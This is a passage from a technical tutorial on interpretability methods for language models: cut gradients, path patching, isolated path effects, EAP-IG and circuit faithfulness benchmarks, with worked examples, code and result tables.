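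Analysts also have to choose whether to cut the gradient through an autoencoder's error or leave it open. In the earlier example with x = 2, the gradient at x was 3, of which 2.7 passed through the feature and 0.3 through the error. Cutting the gradient through the error loses the 0.3, while leaving it open without giving the error its own node makes the 0.3 appear as an edge that seems to bypass the feature.

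Marks and colleagues kept the errors as nodes and also tested their circuits without them. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing only the MLP and attention errors was less damaging. This makes sense because a missing residual stream error affects every route through that layer. These ablations measure what the model loses in the forward pass, and a gradient cut could affect the scores differently.

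### Separate or merged token positions

Researchers often add up a component's scores over all token positions, which treats many nodes as one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. An edge with a score of 0.8 at one token and −0.7 at another has a total of only 0.1, so the circuit may omit it. An edge with a small score at every token can also outrank an edge with a large score at a single token.

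For name completion in GPT-2 small, summing signed scores over positions instead of absolute scores changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Summing the absolute scores instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%. For comparison, applying the same ranking method to different subsets of the data changed less than 4%.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each component a separate node at every token. Edges within a token get the usual edge attribution score. For an edge between tokens, PEAP replaces one query, key or value with its value from the other prompt and recomputes the head's output at the receiving token. With z for the clean output and z* for the recomputed one,

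score = (z* − z) · ∇_z m

Like the QK fix, this takes account of the softmax in this head but not in later ones.

Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, and add up the scores within each span. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose and apply the labels. In one version, they also gave it a mask marking the tokens the studied model's output was most sensitive to.

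They tested the method on name completion in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, year-range completion in GPT-2 small, and gender-biased pronoun readings in Llama-3-8B. Circuits with separate positions matched the models' answers well with far fewer edges than circuits with merged positions, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the year-range task. Labels Claude chose with the mask worked about as well as human ones.

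Part of this advantage comes from how Haklay and colleagues count edges. A circuit with merged positions must include each edge at every token, and each copy counts toward its size. Scores can still cancel within a span, because the method adds them with their signs. All prompts must also contain the same spans in the same order, which rules out many ordinary texts.

### Strong edges without an overall effect

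Causal dependence isn't always transitive, so a chain of strong direct edges doesn't guarantee that its first node affects the output. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it.

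In the example network, a's total effect is zero when B has a slope of −1, even though the edges from a to B and from B to the output both have a size of 1. The chain's score correctly gives its contribution to the total, −1 × 1, but this is not a's overall effect, which also depends on the other routes. Cutting B hides the cancellation altogether.

Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee transitivity. The middle node must lie on every path between the other two, and the first node must be able to give it any value it could take. Single neurons, heads and features are unlikely to meet these conditions, but Mueller suggests that the entire residual vector could serve as the middle node. It meets the first condition if it covers all token positions, but it usually doesn't meet the second. For example, a node might be able to change the residual vector in only one direction, while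 the output depends only on a different direction. The vector then depends on the node and the output depends on the vector, but the output doesn't depend on the node.

Mueller gives an example from a language model of nodes that a circuit omits because they have little effect on the output. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. It contained an attention feature for succession (what comes next in a series), but no edges into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the metric. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also contained features for a citation format common in the prompts, and these may reflect the prompts more than succession.

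In one example, a threshold on output effects removed the nodes that explained an important node. Those nodes may have had only small effects on the output, so the example isn't evidence of cancellation. Cut gradients can find such nodes if the analyst starts the backward pass at the internal feature they influence, as attribution graphs do for their edges. The analyst then has to decide which of the many local influences to keep.

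### Causes that are each enough

Mueller also argues that patching one component at a time misses redundant causes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, taking away one throw changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. The same happens in a network if C = min(1, p + q) and both p and q are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other, because patching only one of them to 0 leaves C at 1.

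| Starting point | Patch | True change in C | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = q = 1 | set p to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = q = 1 | set both to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| p = q = 0 | set p to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = q = 0 | set both to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cutting q doesn't help, because the cut holds q at 1, which is enough to keep C at 1. Taking the gradient on the other prompt reveals p's effect, and Mueller recommends patching in both directions for this reason. We could also average the gradient while p and q fall from 1 to 0 together. The slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so p and q each score −0.5, which adds up to the true joint change. Moving p alone would still miss both effects, since C would stay at 1 throughout.

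Backup heads are a different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. As in the earlier backup example, a gradient on the clean run gives the main head its full score and the backup head none, with or without cuts.

Mueller argues that researchers can miss a redundant cause even though neural networks are continuous and the cause should still have some measurable effect. They apply a threshold to turn the continuous scores into a yes-or-no list, and weak marginal effects drop out. Mueller concedes that simultaneous redundancy hadn't yet been found in large language models, where causes usually add up and each has a visible share of the effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) has since reported connections on the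 name-completion task that act like OR gates, usually between components in nearby layers.

Redundancy also means there may be no single correct candidate set. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

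Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) later measured how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, they patched the heads of GPT-2 small in both directions on 1,000 pairs of name-completion prompts. Restoring one name mover's clean activation in the run on the other prompt improved the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing it in the clean run reduced the difference by only 0.294. They attribute the gap to an interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

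Neither patching direction was better for every head. Patches on the clean run underestimated four backup heads. Redundancy with the name movers can't explain this for three of them, because their effects were about the same whether or not the name movers were working. Patches on the other prompt underestimated the heads that help detect a repeated name, because that prompt had no repeated name. The paper also proves that the interaction is zero if everything after the component is linear over the range of the patch. A graph made linear by cuts and frozen attention therefore can't show an interaction, even if the real model has a large one.

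*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover hidden causes by patching some components while pinning later ones at their clean values. Pinning is the forward-pass counterpart of cutting a gradient. In GPT-2 small, the method raised the measured effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of their backups from 0.74 to 0.60. Since nobody knows in advance which components to pin, the method averages over randomly chosen sets.

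Pinning was less useful for finding whole circuits. The paper's search method, JuntaLearner, patches many heads at once and gradually reduces the number. Three scores measure how much behaviour a circuit preserves alone, how much its removal destroys, and how specific that damage is to the task. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and improved only task specificity on Qwen3-1.7B. Starting with large sets of heads improved all three scores on all three models compared with patching single heads throughout training. But the gain over ordinary single-head patching was small. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on how much behaviour a removal destroys, compared with 0.64 for ordinary single-head patching.

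## How can a cut-gradient result be checked?

The most direct test of a cut gradient is to pin the cut components at their clean values, as in the search method described in the previous section. Cutting the gradient through a component gives the derivative of the metric with that component held fixed, so an analyst can hold it fixed in a real run and compare the result with the gradient's prediction.

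### Rerunning the model with the cut components held

The test takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the output of every cut component.
2. Run the other prompt and store the activation of the source node.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the stored activation at the source, overwrite each cut component with its stored clean output, and let everything else recompute.

The change in the metric between the first and third runs is the direct effect relative to that cut set. The following code computes this effect for the nonlinear version of the example network, with C held fixed, and compares it with the cut gradient of 0.2.

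```python
def run(a, hold={}):
    B = hold.get("B", -0.8 * max(0.0, a - 0.5))
    C = hold.get("C", 0.5 * (a + B))
    return a + B + C, {"B": B, "C": C}

y, clean = run(1.0)
for change in [-0.1, -1.0]:
    held, _ = run(1.0 + change, hold={"C": clean["C"]})
    print(change, round(held - y, 3), round(0.2 * change, 3))
```

For a small change of −0.1, the rerun and the gradient both give −0.02. For the full patch, the rerun gives −0.6 and the gradient gives −0.2. Testing the small change as well separates two kinds of error. If the rerun and the gradient disagree even for the small change, there is probably a bug, such as a detach in the wrong place. If they disagree only for the full patch, the code is right and the network is too nonlinear for a linear estimate of a change that large.

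If the gradient method also froze attention patterns or normalization denominators, the rerun has to freeze them too. Another rerun that recomputes them shows how much the freezing left out. The intervention tests of attribution graphs kept attention frozen, so they couldn't measure this.

### Path patching

Holding whole components fixed is too coarse to isolate the effect of one connection. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their 2022 work on name completion to measure how a sender head affects the query, key or value input of a receiver head. It needs a run on each prompt, a run that changes the sender and records the receiver's input, and a run that gives the receiver that recorded input. The last two runs are the interventions that define an edge effect in the third section.

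Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. They copy every node that feeds more than one other node, so that each reader has its own copy, and repeat this back to the input. Every path through the network then starts at a separate copy of the input. For the example network, this gives

y = a₁ + B(a₂) + C(a₃ + B(a₄))

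The experimenter can now send the clean value down some paths and the other prompt's value down the rest. Cutting B corresponds to changing only a₁ and a₃. With the linear B and a patch from 1 to 0, that change gives y = 0 − 0.8 + 0.5 · (0 − 0.8) = −1.2, the same result as holding B at its clean value.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mainly use the method to test claims about which paths matter. A hypothesis lists the important paths. They keep the clean input on those paths, put the other prompt on all the others, and measure how far the output moves. The average size of this movement is the unexplained effect, and

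proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / total effect

Suppose we claim that the route through B and then C doesn't matter. Setting only a₄ to 0 raises y from 0.3 to 0.7, so the unexplained effect is 0.4. The total effect is 0.3, so the proportion explained is −33%. The proportion can be negative because the routes partly cancel, which can make the total effect smaller than the effect of one route.

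They tried this on induction heads, which the sixth section introduced. In the simplest account, an induction head's queries and values read the tokens directly, and its keys read the output of one earlier head that records the previous token. They tested this account on 100,000 passages of web text, using a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. On a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring the induction heads, the claim about values explained 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7%, and the claim about keys 53.3%. All three together explained only 28.2%. The indirect routes through other first-layer heads, which the simple account leaves out, therefore had a large combined effect.

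The choice of metric can hide such failures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that averaging the loss before comparing can make a hypothesis look accurate when it makes some predictions better and others worse. When a model is nearly always right and confident, replacing the whole input raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis explains almost 100% of the effect.

### Isolating a single path

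An edge effect still includes every route from the receiver to the output, such as the direct 0.8 and the 0.4 through C that make up the effect of the edge from a to B. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects), measure these separately by following one complete path from the embeddings to the logits. For a path through nodes 1, 2, 3 and so on, with hₖ for the clean input to node k and fₖ for the function it computes, the changes are

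Δ₁ = f₁(h₁′) − f₁(h₁)

Δ₂ = f₂(h₂ + Δ₁) − f₂(h₂)

Δ₃ = f₃(h₃ + Δ₂) − f₃(h₃)

Here h₁′ is the first node's input on the other prompt. Each node receives only its clean input plus the change from the node before it. The method adds the last change to the final residual stream and recomputes the logits. For the path from a through B and C, the changes are −1, 0.8 and 0.4, which gives the share of 0.4 that the edge effect couldn't separate. The method uses no gradient, so a saturated softmax or a switched-off neuron on the path responds to that change as it really would.

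There are too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its contribution exceeds a threshold. They assume that extending a path never increases its contribution, but cancellation can break this assumption. In the example network, removing C changes the output by only 0.1, so a search with a threshold of 0.2 would drop C and never find the path from a through C, which carries 0.5.

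On name completion in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The two circuits therefore match much more closely in their components than in how those components connect.

### What each measurement costs

| Measurement on one prompt pair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gradient scores for all nodes | two forward passes and one backward pass |
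| The same scores for another cut set | one more backward pass |
| Gradients averaged over m points | m forward and backward passes |
| Real patch, with or without held components | one forward pass per node and cut set, plus the two recording runs |
| Path patching | four forward passes per edge, two of which all edges can share |
| Isolated path | one evaluation of each component on the path, plus the logits |

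The graph of Qwen 3 8B in the third section has 195,865 edges, and path patching all of them would take almost 400,000 forward passes for each prompt pair. Patching one isolated path takes much less compute, because only the components on it have to run again, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In practice, researchers have to use gradients to choose what to test, and can then check a small part of the result with real patches.

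### A sequence of checks

The first check is to compare the cut and uncut scores, which takes almost no compute. A large difference means that the cut components carry much of the node's influence. If the scores have opposite signs, the influence through those components opposes and outweighs the influence that remains after the cut. Equal scores are harder to interpret because the cut components may do nothing, may offset one another, or may include a backup that is inactive on the clean run.

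Next, the analyst should patch the highest-scoring nodes normally to check their uncut scores, then again with the cut components held to check their cut scores. This exposes nodes whose scores are too high, but not important nodes that scored too low, so the analyst should also patch a random sample of low-scoring nodes. If 300 random nodes all have small effects, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the low-scoring nodes have large ones. In a graph with a million neurons, that could still be about 10,000 neurons.

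Kramár and colleagues have a stronger test for missed nodes. They patch many random subsets of nodes at once. For each node outside the top of the ranking, they subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect that the ranking missed. Every run provides information about every node, so testing a whole set of prompts takes much less compute than patching the top 1,024 nodes on each pair. The test assumes that the effects of different nodes roughly add up, which is doubtful where nodes compensate for each other. It also measures total effects, so to test cut scores the analyst would have to hold the cut components at their clean values in every run.

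If cut and uncut scores differ, the analyst can look for the mediator by releasing one cut at a time. Suppose node a has a gradient of 1 with B and C both cut. Releasing only B lowers it to 0.2, and releasing only C raises it to 1.5. These changes, −0.8 and 0.5, add up to −0.3, but releasing both changes the gradient by −0.7. The remaining −0.4 comes from the route through B and then C, which carries gradient only when neither is cut. If no single release explains the difference, the influence probably runs through a chain, and the analyst should release components together. Releasing them one after another without cutting them again always accounts for the whole difference, but each component's share depends on the order. B accounts for −0.8 if released first and −1.2 if released second.

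The final check is to exchange the prompts and repeat both the gradients and the reruns. In the nonlinear network with C cut, the gradient at a is 0.2 when we start from a = 1 and 1 when we start from a = 0. The held reruns give a change of 0.6 in both directions, so only the linear estimate was wrong. In the product y = a · m with m = a from the sixth section, the reruns themselves differ. With m held at its starting value, patching a from 1 to 0 lowers y by 1, but patching it from 0 to 1 changes nothing. The direct effect here depends on the value at which we hold the mediator, so a better estimate would not remove the difference.

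| What disagrees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Cut gradient and a small held patch | a misplaced detach, or a rerun that holds different things |
| Cut gradient and the full held patch only | curvature in an open component or in the metric |
| Cut and uncut gradients | influence through the cut components |
| Held and normal patches, although the two gradients agree | a mediator that responds only to a large change, such as a backup |
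| A low score and a large real effect | saturation, or direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel |
| Gradients in the two directions, although the held reruns agree | curvature |
| Held reruns in the two directions | interaction between the source and the cut components |

### Averaging gradients between the two inputs

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is a common remedy for curvature. Hanna and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It keeps the edge score from the third section but replaces the gradient on the clean run with an average over m runs:

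score(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · (1/m) Σₖ (gradient at v's input on run k)

The inputs to these runs lie at equal steps on the straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts. In the nonlinear example, B's slope is zero over the first half of the path from a = 0 to a = 1 and −0.8 over the second half, so its average is −0.4. The edge from a to B then scores 0.6, its exact effect, while the gradient at a = 1 alone gives 1.2. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because the divergence's gradient is zero only on the clean run. But KL divergence doesn't show whether an edge helps or harms the right answer.

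A straight line can still lie mostly in flat regions. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses the intermediate points adaptively. Another variant takes points on the line between two activations instead of two inputs, as Marks and colleagues did for features.

Averaging corrects less error when the gradients contain cuts. It can't restore influence through a cut component, because the gradient through that component is zero at every point. It can also introduce a new error, because a detach holds a component at its value on the current run, and that value changes from one step to the next. For y = a · m with m = a, the cut gradient on the clean run is 1 and correctly predicts a direct effect of −1. On the run with a = 0.5, the detached m is also 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5. The average over the whole line is also about 0.5, which changes the estimate to −0.5.

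Overwriting m with its stored clean value at every step, instead of only detaching it, avoids this. The same applies to frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators. If the source and mediator interact, averaging with a plain detach estimates the source's share of a change in which everything moves together, rather than the natural direct effect.

### How gradient-based circuits score

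Most published tests of gradient methods evaluate a whole circuit, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark did for GIM in the sixth section. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the benchmark's definition of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

The benchmark calculates this for nine circuits containing 0.1% to 50% of the model. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best and a circuit that outperforms the model scores worse than one that matches it. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

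The table lists CPR and then CMD for three combinations of task and model. The ensemble averages the scores of several gradient methods and a slower method that learns which edges to keep.

| Method | Name completion, GPT-2 small | Name completion, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
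| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Isolated paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Real patches of single edges | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |

Averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, raised CPR in all 11 combinations that Arad and colleagues list. CMD improved in only four, stayed the same in four and got worse in three. EAP-IG is therefore clearly better at finding components that promote the right answer, but not consistently better at reproducing what the model does. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their path search did badly on Qwen because it found too few edges in the deeper model.

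One team in the shared task noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores didn't have a stable sign. Together with two changes to how they selected edges, this gave CMD scores of 0.01 to 0.08 in eight of the nine combinations they entered and 0.45 in the ninth, Llama on multiple choice. Resampling is also useful for cut scores, because the prompt often determines whether a node's direct and indirect effects cancel.

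A circuit can also matter for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (see the sixth section) compared each task's shared circuit with the separate circuits for 1,000 examples of the task, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With heads and MLPs as nodes, the shared circuit typically covered 88.6% of an example's own circuit under EAP-IG. Setting the shared circuit to zero usually harmed performance on the task more than removing random components of the same kinds. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, and accuracy differed by only 0.7 percentage points.

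Single neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the shared circuit covered only 3.9% of a typical example's neurons. Autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. An analyst who finds a mediator by releasing cuts should therefore repeat the test on an unrelated task.

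All these methods also depend on the second prompt. If it differs from the clean prompt in wording or length as well as in the feature under study, the change in activation reflects all of these differences. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second prompt. It words each of 100 examples in five ways, takes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and looks for a few directions that the gradients share. A head or MLP matrix ranks highly if it accounts for a large part of those directions.

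They tested this on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and report results similar to or better than edge attribution methods. On name completion in GPT-2 small, their ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, and EAP-IG did equally well. Ranking by the size of the same gradients did worse than their method on all six tasks they plot. However, the main text describes restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, while a figure caption describes inserting corrupted activations, and the two experiments can rank heads differently. The gradients also contain no cuts, so a good ranking shows that a component matters but not whether it acts directly.

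### Why a faithful circuit can have the wrong edges

A faithfulness score depends on which components and edges the circuit contains, not on the numbers attached to them. Suppose two analysts graph the linear example network, and one of them forgets to cut the gradient at the intermediate components.

| Edge | Slope with cuts | Slope without cuts |
|---|---|---|
| a → B | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| a → C | 0.5 | 0.1 |
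| a → output | 1 | 0.3 |
| B → C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B → output | 1 | 1.5 |
| C → output | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.05, both analysts keep all six edges. Both circuits output 0.3 and have a faithfulness of exactly 1, although three of the second analyst's labels are wrong. Patching a to 0 while holding B and C at their clean values exposes the error. The output falls by 1, as the first graph predicts, whereas the second graph predicts a fall of 0.3.

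Conversely, correct scores for single edges don't guarantee a faithful circuit when the benchmark removes thousands of edges together. The real edge patches in the benchmark table measure each edge's effect without a linear approximation, but their circuits for Qwen had much worse CMD scores than those from EAP-IG.

The two tests also hold the excluded components at different values. A cut keeps their values from the clean prompt, while the benchmark uses their values from the other prompt. If the circuit leaves out B, the output is 0.3 with the clean prompt's values and 1.5 with the other prompt's.

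Chen, Yang and colleagues likewise argue in *Skill Path* that circuits chosen for faithful output can lose the causal dependencies between connected components, and they extract chains of components instead. The connections therefore need to be measured separately, preferably with an estimate of uncertainty. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. It reports the effects between heads separately from their direct effects, with confidence intervals from 500 resamples of 2,000 test cases. One first-layer head changed the outputs of its four targets by 1.19 to 1.45, and another changed those of the same targets by 0.85 to 0.90, a difference far larger than the uncertainty. These figures are distances between a target's outputs before and after the patch, so they have no sign and can't show whether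 two connections oppose each other.
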